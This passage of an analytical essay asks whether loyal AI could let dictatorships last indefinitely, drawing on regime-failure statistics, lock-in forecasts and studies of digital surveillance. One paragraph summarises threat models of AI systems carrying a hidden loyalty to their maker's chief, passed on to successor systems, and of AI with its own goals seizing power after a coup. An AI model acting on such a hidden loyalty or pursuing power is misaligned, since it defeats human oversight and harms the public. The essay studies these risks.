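| Source of instability | Recorded exits that match | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Foreign powers remove a leader or replace a regime | Elites who lose faith after contact with richer countries |
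| Ageing and death | Leaders die in office | Most regimes survive these deaths |
| New technology and social change | None | It could contribute to any kind of exit |
| Internal rebellion | Coups, uprisings, civil wars and assassinations | Many coups replace the leader and keep the regime |

The historical record fits the lock-in argument best on internal rebellion, which loyal AI would address most directly and which caused most forced exits in Svolik's count. Foreign intervention caused the fewest, and only world dominance would remove that threat. A dictator with loyal AI might therefore escape most of the usual dangers without conquering other countries. Totalitarian regimes are a partial exception, because foreign armies destroyed several of the best-known ones.

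Some exits are missing from the four sources, including lost elections, concessions to public pressure to democratize, and changes of regime that the ruling group makes itself. A defender of the lock-in argument could reply that rulers usually accept defeat because they doubt the army would back them if they refused, and that loyal AI would remove this doubt. That is plausible for many lost elections, but it doesn't cover leaders who come to want something different, as Gorbachev did.

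Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman address changes of mind elsewhere, when they discuss methods for keeping an institution's goals fixed. Part of the case for permanent autocracy therefore depends on these methods, which are the step they are least sure of. The case also depends on the ruler's willingness to bind himself, because the regime could still change if he kept the power to revise his own goals.

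A footnote in *AGI and Lock-in* adds that coups can increase stability by stopping leaders from making changes. Something similar happened in the Soviet Union. After Nikita Khrushchev exposed Stalin's crimes and released most of the slave labourers, his colleagues peacefully removed him in 1964 and ended public discussion of the party's past. If AI made leaders impossible to remove, the people who most want to preserve a regime would also lose this way of stopping leaders from changing it.

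### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops the argument about internal rebellion. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to run the economy. Any of them can refuse, which limits the dictator's power and spreads some of it through society. AI systems that matched or surpassed people in these jobs could remove that limit if they were loyal to one person.

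They describe how this might happen without an open power grab. During a confrontation with a rival power, a government buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the army is in a hurry. The builders train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations they carry out illegal orders. Once in power, a leader could use AI workers to defeat strikes, and could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him. *How to make the future better* extends the point from the army to the whole economy, arguing that human labour would soon lose its value and that one person could in principle control everything that replaced it.

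This would remove the threat that makes rulers share power in Svolik's model. In the earlier example, an ally gets 6 by staying loyal after a power grab and would get 10 under a successor who shared power, so he rebels only if the chance of success is above 60%. If robots that obeyed the ruler cut that chance to 5%, rebelling would be worth 0.5, and the ruler could take almost everything without provoking a revolt. He would be an established autocrat in Svolik's sense, perhaps without the years of purges that Stalin needed. He would also be stronger than Stalin, who still needed millions of people to run the army and the state.

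In the same model, such a plan could fail because the allies can still rebel before the robots arrive, and they have good reason to if they understand what is coming. But they may not be sure, as with the general whose dismissal might have been innocent. A foreign threat gives the ruler a reasonable excuse for automating the army, and by the time his allies learn his real purpose, they may be too weak to act.

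An army of machines under a single command would have no factions like those that brought down one ruler after another in Benin. It would also remove the weakness that Geddes and colleagues emphasize, which is that a ruler's supporters cannot keep their promises.

A dictator who replaced his generals with AI would need to know whom it really obeyed. Davidson and colleagues warn that the head of an AI company could have his systems build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors until systems loyal to him were running military equipment. Such systems could seize power from a dictator as easily as from an elected government. AI with goals of its own might also help a coup succeed and then take power itself. The dictator would therefore still depend on the people who built and inspected his AI, unless he could also control or replace them.

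### Estimates of the risk

Stephen Clare tried to estimate the probability of permanent totalitarianism in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 profile for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. In his account, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate all or much of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. He names three forces that have stopped past regimes: competition from other states, resistance at home, and the succession problem. AI could give one state a decisive military lead, detect resistance early, and continue to pursue a dictator's goals after his death.

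Clare illustrates how long totalitarian regimes have lasted with Nazi Germany (12 years), the Soviet Union (79) and North Korea's Kim dynasty (76 and counting). The Soviet figure should be about 74. The choice of famous cases is a bigger problem, since two of the three lasted more than five times as long as the median autocratic regime. Elsewhere the profile says totalitarian regimes have fallen through war, resistance movements and the deaths of dictators. This list leaves out coups and includes dictators' deaths, which most regimes survive.

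The profile's estimate for roughly the next century multiplies three probabilities:

| Step | Clare's estimate |
|---|---|
| Technology makes entrenchment possible | 25% |
| A leader or group tries to use it | 25% |
| They gain a decisive advantage and succeed | 5% |
| All three | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |

An earlier version of the article gave a much lower figure. It put the chance that an AI system would give its owner a decisive edge at 10%, the chance that a totalitarian state would control that system at 3%, and the chance of permanent entrenchment at 1%. The product is 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours says it updated the article in response to feedback. The update raised the estimate about a hundredfold without any new evidence about how regimes fall. Neither version bases its numbers on historical failure rates, and Clare says he is very uncertain about all of them.

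The newer figure is close to Caplan's. His 5% over a thousand years is about 0.5% a century if the risk is spread evenly. The agreement is weak support for either number, because both are guesses and Caplan's regime has to last only a thousand years.

David Althaus, who has written about the risks from malevolent leaders, objected that the earlier figure of 1 in 30,000 covered too narrow an outcome. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future, but thought it considerably more likely, perhaps above 1%, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a smaller but still significant share indefinitely. Clare had argued that other countries would have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus replied that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did before and during the Second World War. He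 put autocracies' present share of world output at perhaps 20–25%, and suggested that a coalition of them might keep a similar share of the future if neither side could easily defeat the other.

The objection still applies to the revised estimate. Clare writes that taking over one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, yet the last step in his estimate requires a decisive advantage over rivals. A regime that was safe within its own borders might not need that advantage. Althaus's extrapolation has a different weakness because it concerns autocracies as a group, which could keep their share of world output even if every one of today's regimes were replaced by another autocracy.

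The philosopher William MacAskill makes a broader forecast in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much possible futures differ in how good they are, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the fall will come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. His summary of the paper, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings among those causes. The first and third correspond to *AGI and Lock-in*'s solutions to rebellion and ageing. MacAskill's forecast is much larger than Clare's, but the two don't conflict, because MacAskill's also includes the lasting effects of settling space and designing new kinds of beings, which could occur without a dictator.

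## Whether past rates can be carried over to regimes that use AI

Caplan, Clare and MacAskill made their estimates without using historical failure rates. Those rates can still be used to work out how much AI would have to reduce a regime's risk of failure for it to last the millions of years that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University has used them to calculate how much longer dictators would rule if they didn't age.

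### Leaders who do not age

Sandberg took databases of political leaders and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It treats a leader's risk of losing power in a given year as a baseline multiplied by a factor for each of his characteristics. With age as the only characteristic, the model is:

risk = baseline(years in office) × e^(*b* × age)

The baseline can vary in any way over a leader's time in office, and *b* is estimated from the data. If each year of age raised the risk by 3%, for example, a 70-year-old would face about 1.8 times the risk of a 50-year-old who had ruled for just as long. To model a leader who doesn't age, one can fix his age at the age when he took power.

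Sandberg found that authoritarian leaders lasted about 12 years on average and would have lasted about four years longer without ageing. In his account, a dictator's risk of losing power is high at first, falls as he gets rid of rivals, and later slowly rises again, partly because of age. Few dictators stay in power long enough for ageing to matter much, because ambitious people around them usually remove them first.

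He described the model in a 2018 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast and doesn't appear to have published it in full, so it is hard to check which leaders it covers or how uncertain the four-year figure is. Even so, the figure appears in *AGI and Lock-in* and in a comment under Howard's *Forever Leaders* (2024), a short post about dictators who never die.

One participant in an online debate about life extension found the result only somewhat reassuring. He worried that a rare dictator could hold a country for a thousand years, and doubted that the data were rich enough to reveal one. Suppose 98 out of 100 dictators last 12 years and the other two would last a thousand if they lived long enough. As long as people age, those two die in office after perhaps 30 years, and the group's average is only 12.4 years. Without ageing, the average would be almost 32 years, and the two would account for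 nearly two thirds of the group's total years in power.

Caplan thinks Stalin was such a ruler. According to 80,000 Hours, he put the chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Over the 65 years from Stalin's death to the podcast, that implies about a 0.3% chance of losing power each year. Sandberg's ageless dictators, who last 16 years on average, would have about a 6% chance each year, and fewer than 2% of them would still be in power after 65 years. Both estimates could be right if Stalin was far more secure than the average dictator, as Svolik's idea of an established autocrat suggests.

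The four-year gain also depends on every other risk staying the same. If each risk is constant from year to year, a rise from 12 years to 16 means that ageing accounts for about 2 percentage points of a yearly risk of 8%. The table shows what happens if something else, such as loyal AI, reduces the remaining 6%.

| Risks other than ageing | Average tenure with ageing | Average tenure without ageing |
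|---|---|---|
| As in the past | 12 years | 16 years |
| Halved | 19 years | 32 years |
| Cut by nine tenths | 37 years | 160 years |

The calculation is crude because the risk from ageing isn't constant. But it shows why ending ageing might have added little to the rule of past dictators, yet could greatly prolong the rule of one whom nobody could overthrow.

### Removing one cause at a time

The same arithmetic applies to coups. Two thirds of the leaders in Svolik's data lost power unconstitutionally, and coups removed two thirds of those, or perhaps 45% of all the leaders. If each cause of removal operates independently and at a constant rate, eliminating coups would leave 55% of the risk and multiply expected tenure by 1/0.55, or about 1.8. An average of seven years would become about 13. Eliminating 90% of the risk would multiply expected tenure by ten, and eliminating 99% by a hundred.

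A regime would need a failure rate of about 0.00007% a year to have an even chance of surviving a million years. Monarchies, the most durable type on record, have failed at a rate of 2% a year, which is almost 30,000 times higher. AI would have to remove more than 99.99% of the risk that monarchies have faced.

If AI reduces some causes of regime failure more than others, the causes it reduces least will limit how long a regime can expect to last. For example, a regime might have a 2% chance of failing each year, with 1.9 percentage points from coups and uprisings and 0.1 from foreign invasion. If AI ended coups and uprisings completely, the regime would still have only about an even chance of lasting 700 years, and only a lower risk of invasion could improve those odds.

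However, the causes may not be independent. A single AI system that obeyed the ruler could stop coups, put down uprisings and make it safe to ignore a lost election, removing several risks at once. If the system failed, those risks could all return. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of failing in a way that brought down the regime, for instance because someone had secretly built in a loyalty to someone else, the regime would be no safer than the one whose only risk was invasion.

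Removing one danger might also increase another, if officers who could no longer stage a coup backed a protest movement instead. Coups have become much rarer since the Cold War, which allows a rough test. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) extends the regime data to 2017. Coups ended about a third of the regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000 but only 9% of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, while the share that fell to protests rose from 16% to 23%. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) reports a larger shift in sub-Saharan Africa, where coups and assassinations caused 70% of autocrats' exits between 1960 and 1989 and 25% after that.

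These figures are shares, and one cause's share can grow just because another cause has declined. If about 5% of regimes fell each year before 2001, coups toppled about 1.7% a year and protests 0.8%. Afterwards, the total was 3.7%, with coups at about 0.3% and protests at 0.9%. The total fell by about as much as the coup rate, as we would expect if the causes were independent. This test is weak because only about four regimes fell to coups in the later period, but it gives no sign that preventing coups led to more revolutions.

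### What 280 regimes cannot rule out

Older regimes fail less often, which could be because weak regimes drop out early or because survivors grow stronger. If the decline comes only from weak regimes dropping out, it would be a mistake to extend the trend until the risk reaches zero. In the earlier mix of regimes failing at 2% and 13% a year, for example, the average never goes below 2%. If survivors do grow stronger, the rate can keep falling. The two patterns can look the same for the first few decades.

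The data also can't rule out a rare and extremely durable kind of regime. If one regime in a hundred were like this, a sample of 280 would still have a 6% chance of containing none. Such a regime would also be hard to recognize, because about a quarter of ordinary monarchies, with a 2% chance of failing each year, would survive the 65 years the data cover.

Even if ten regimes all survived the whole period, they would provide only 650 country-years without a failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5% a year. At that rate, half of such regimes would fall within 140 years. To show directly that the rate was as low as 0.00007%, researchers would need more than four million country-years without a collapse. The data from Geddes and colleagues cover 4,587 country-years. Any case for or against permanence therefore has to rest on how AI would affect each cause of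 failure.

### Digital repression and the survival of regimes

Frantz and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such an effect. They combined experts' ratings of six government practices, including internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring, into an index of digital repression. They compared this index with the 41 regime collapses between 2001 and 2017, leaving out foreign invasions.

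Frantz and colleagues found that regimes that used more digital repression fell less often. A one-unit difference on their digital repression index, slightly more than a standard deviation, was associated with a yearly risk of falling about 1.3 percentage points lower. Against an average risk of 3.7%, that would extend the time in which half of regimes fall from about 18 years to 28. But the result was not statistically significant under two other common methods. When they tested whether a regime became safer after increasing its own digital repression, the effect was close to zero.

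The first comparison may partly reflect which regimes choose these tools. North Korea scores highest on the index, but its regime was already more than half a century old when the ratings began. The bias could also run the other way, because a government that expects trouble has more reason to repress. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) summarizes a game-theoretic model in which governments foresee that new technology will help their opponents organize, and increase repression before any protest begins. If the most threatened regimes repress the most, a simple comparison will make repression look less useful than it is.

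Digital repression did seem to reduce protest. When a regime's score rose by one unit, the chance of at least one protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points from a baseline of 58%. This helps explain why the effect on survival was hard to find. Protests toppled a little under 1% of regimes a year, so preventing about a tenth of those collapses would lower the overall yearly collapse rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is far too small a change to detect in a sample with 41 collapses.

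Governments that increased digital repression also used more torture and political killing, probably because better information helps them choose their targets. Similarly, Xu (2020) found that Chinese counties spent more on public security and arrested more political activists after they gained digital surveillance systems.

### Facial recognition and protest

Police forces also buy more surveillance where they have had trouble, which makes its effects difficult to isolate. In China, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that a rise of one standard deviation in local unrest raised purchases of facial-recognition AI in the next quarter by about 0.2 standard deviations. Someone who simply compared places would therefore find more AI where there was more unrest, and might conclude that the AI did nothing to reduce unrest, or even increased it.

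Weather affects how likely protests are, and the police don't control it, so Beraja and colleagues checked whether protest-friendly weather produced less unrest in places whose police had already bought more AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI purchases cut the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter, and an extra standard deviation of AI and high-resolution cameras bought together cut it by about half. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference. The main estimate is somewhat imprecise, since in two of the four versions it was significant only at the 10% level.

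Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a modest example of a government needing fewer people to keep order. But the study concerns local unrest in China, where the regime never came close to falling, and according to the study, AI is not the main reason for China's stability.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a larger study presented in August 2026, helps explain how cameras and facial recognition work together. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from China and matched their locations to 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, they discouraged protests within about 200 metres,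 but some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. The likely explanation is that cameras make people choose another spot, while facial recognition lets the police find organizers before a protest grows. The city-level result is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may differ in other ways.

Total recorded dissent in China has nevertheless kept rising, according to figures cited in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). This is compatible with the Chinese studies, because protest might have risen faster without the technology. The paper suggests that AI may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones, who already had informants and neighbourhood committees. If so, AI's largest effect could be to help new regimes survive their early years, when many have failed.

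Such governments can now buy the equipment abroad. Eleven African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, according to a study reported in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). Carter and Carter examined 153 projects by the Chinese company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated what would have happened in each recipient country without the project by using countries that had none, matched to the recipient's earlier history. Surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and arrests for online posts increased in autocracies but not in democracies.

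This method handles the selection problem better than a simple comparison, but it can't account for a threat that arose just as the equipment arrived. Carter and Carter also found no sign that Huawei's projects went disproportionately to countries with recent coup attempts. But they measured repression, and none of these studies from 2025 and 2026 measures whether the regimes lasted longer.

### How surveillance fails

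People who plan to overthrow a government are rare, so most of the people flagged by a system that searches for them will be innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would find nearly all ten and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. The government could arrest everyone flagged and anger the public, or raise the threshold for flagging people and miss some of the real threats.

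They argue that no amount of computing power can change this. But the number of false alarms depends on the error rate, and would fall to about 100 at 99.99% accuracy. AI systems might also investigate each alarm cheaply. Their other objections are harder to overcome. People learn which words and routes attract attention and avoid them, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors.

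Repression can also make the data AI learns from less reliable. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) describes an experiment with censorship in China, where AI became less accurate at spotting forbidden content as earlier censorship and repression increased. People who censor themselves leave few examples of what they really think. Accuracy fell most in crises, when people suddenly expressed the views they had been hiding. *When Digital Repression Backfires* (Sriyai, 2025) warns that clumsy controls can even provoke a revolt.

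China's pandemic controls failed in a similar way. The government used health codes on people's phones to control who could travel, and in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from protesting about their frozen savings. That November, demonstrators across the country held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks and detained some of the protesters. Surveillance had not prevented the protests, but the regime was never close to collapse.

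Iran's government had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian note that these did not stop millions of people from joining an uprising in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived because its forces and foreign militias were willing to fire on the crowds, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), Lian makes the general point that even a government that can see everything depends on enforcers, who may shirk, defect or disobey. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, starts from the same fact in an essay quoted in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026). But like Davidson and colleagues, he expects AI to remove this limit.

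Research on surveillance can't settle that disagreement, because it mostly concerns the public. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, point out that studies of digital repression tend to overlook rivals within the elite, although insiders oust most authoritarian leaders. A camera network may help a ruler watch his generals, but he still needs them to command the army. No government has yet replaced its soldiers with machines, so there is no data on how often such regimes fall.
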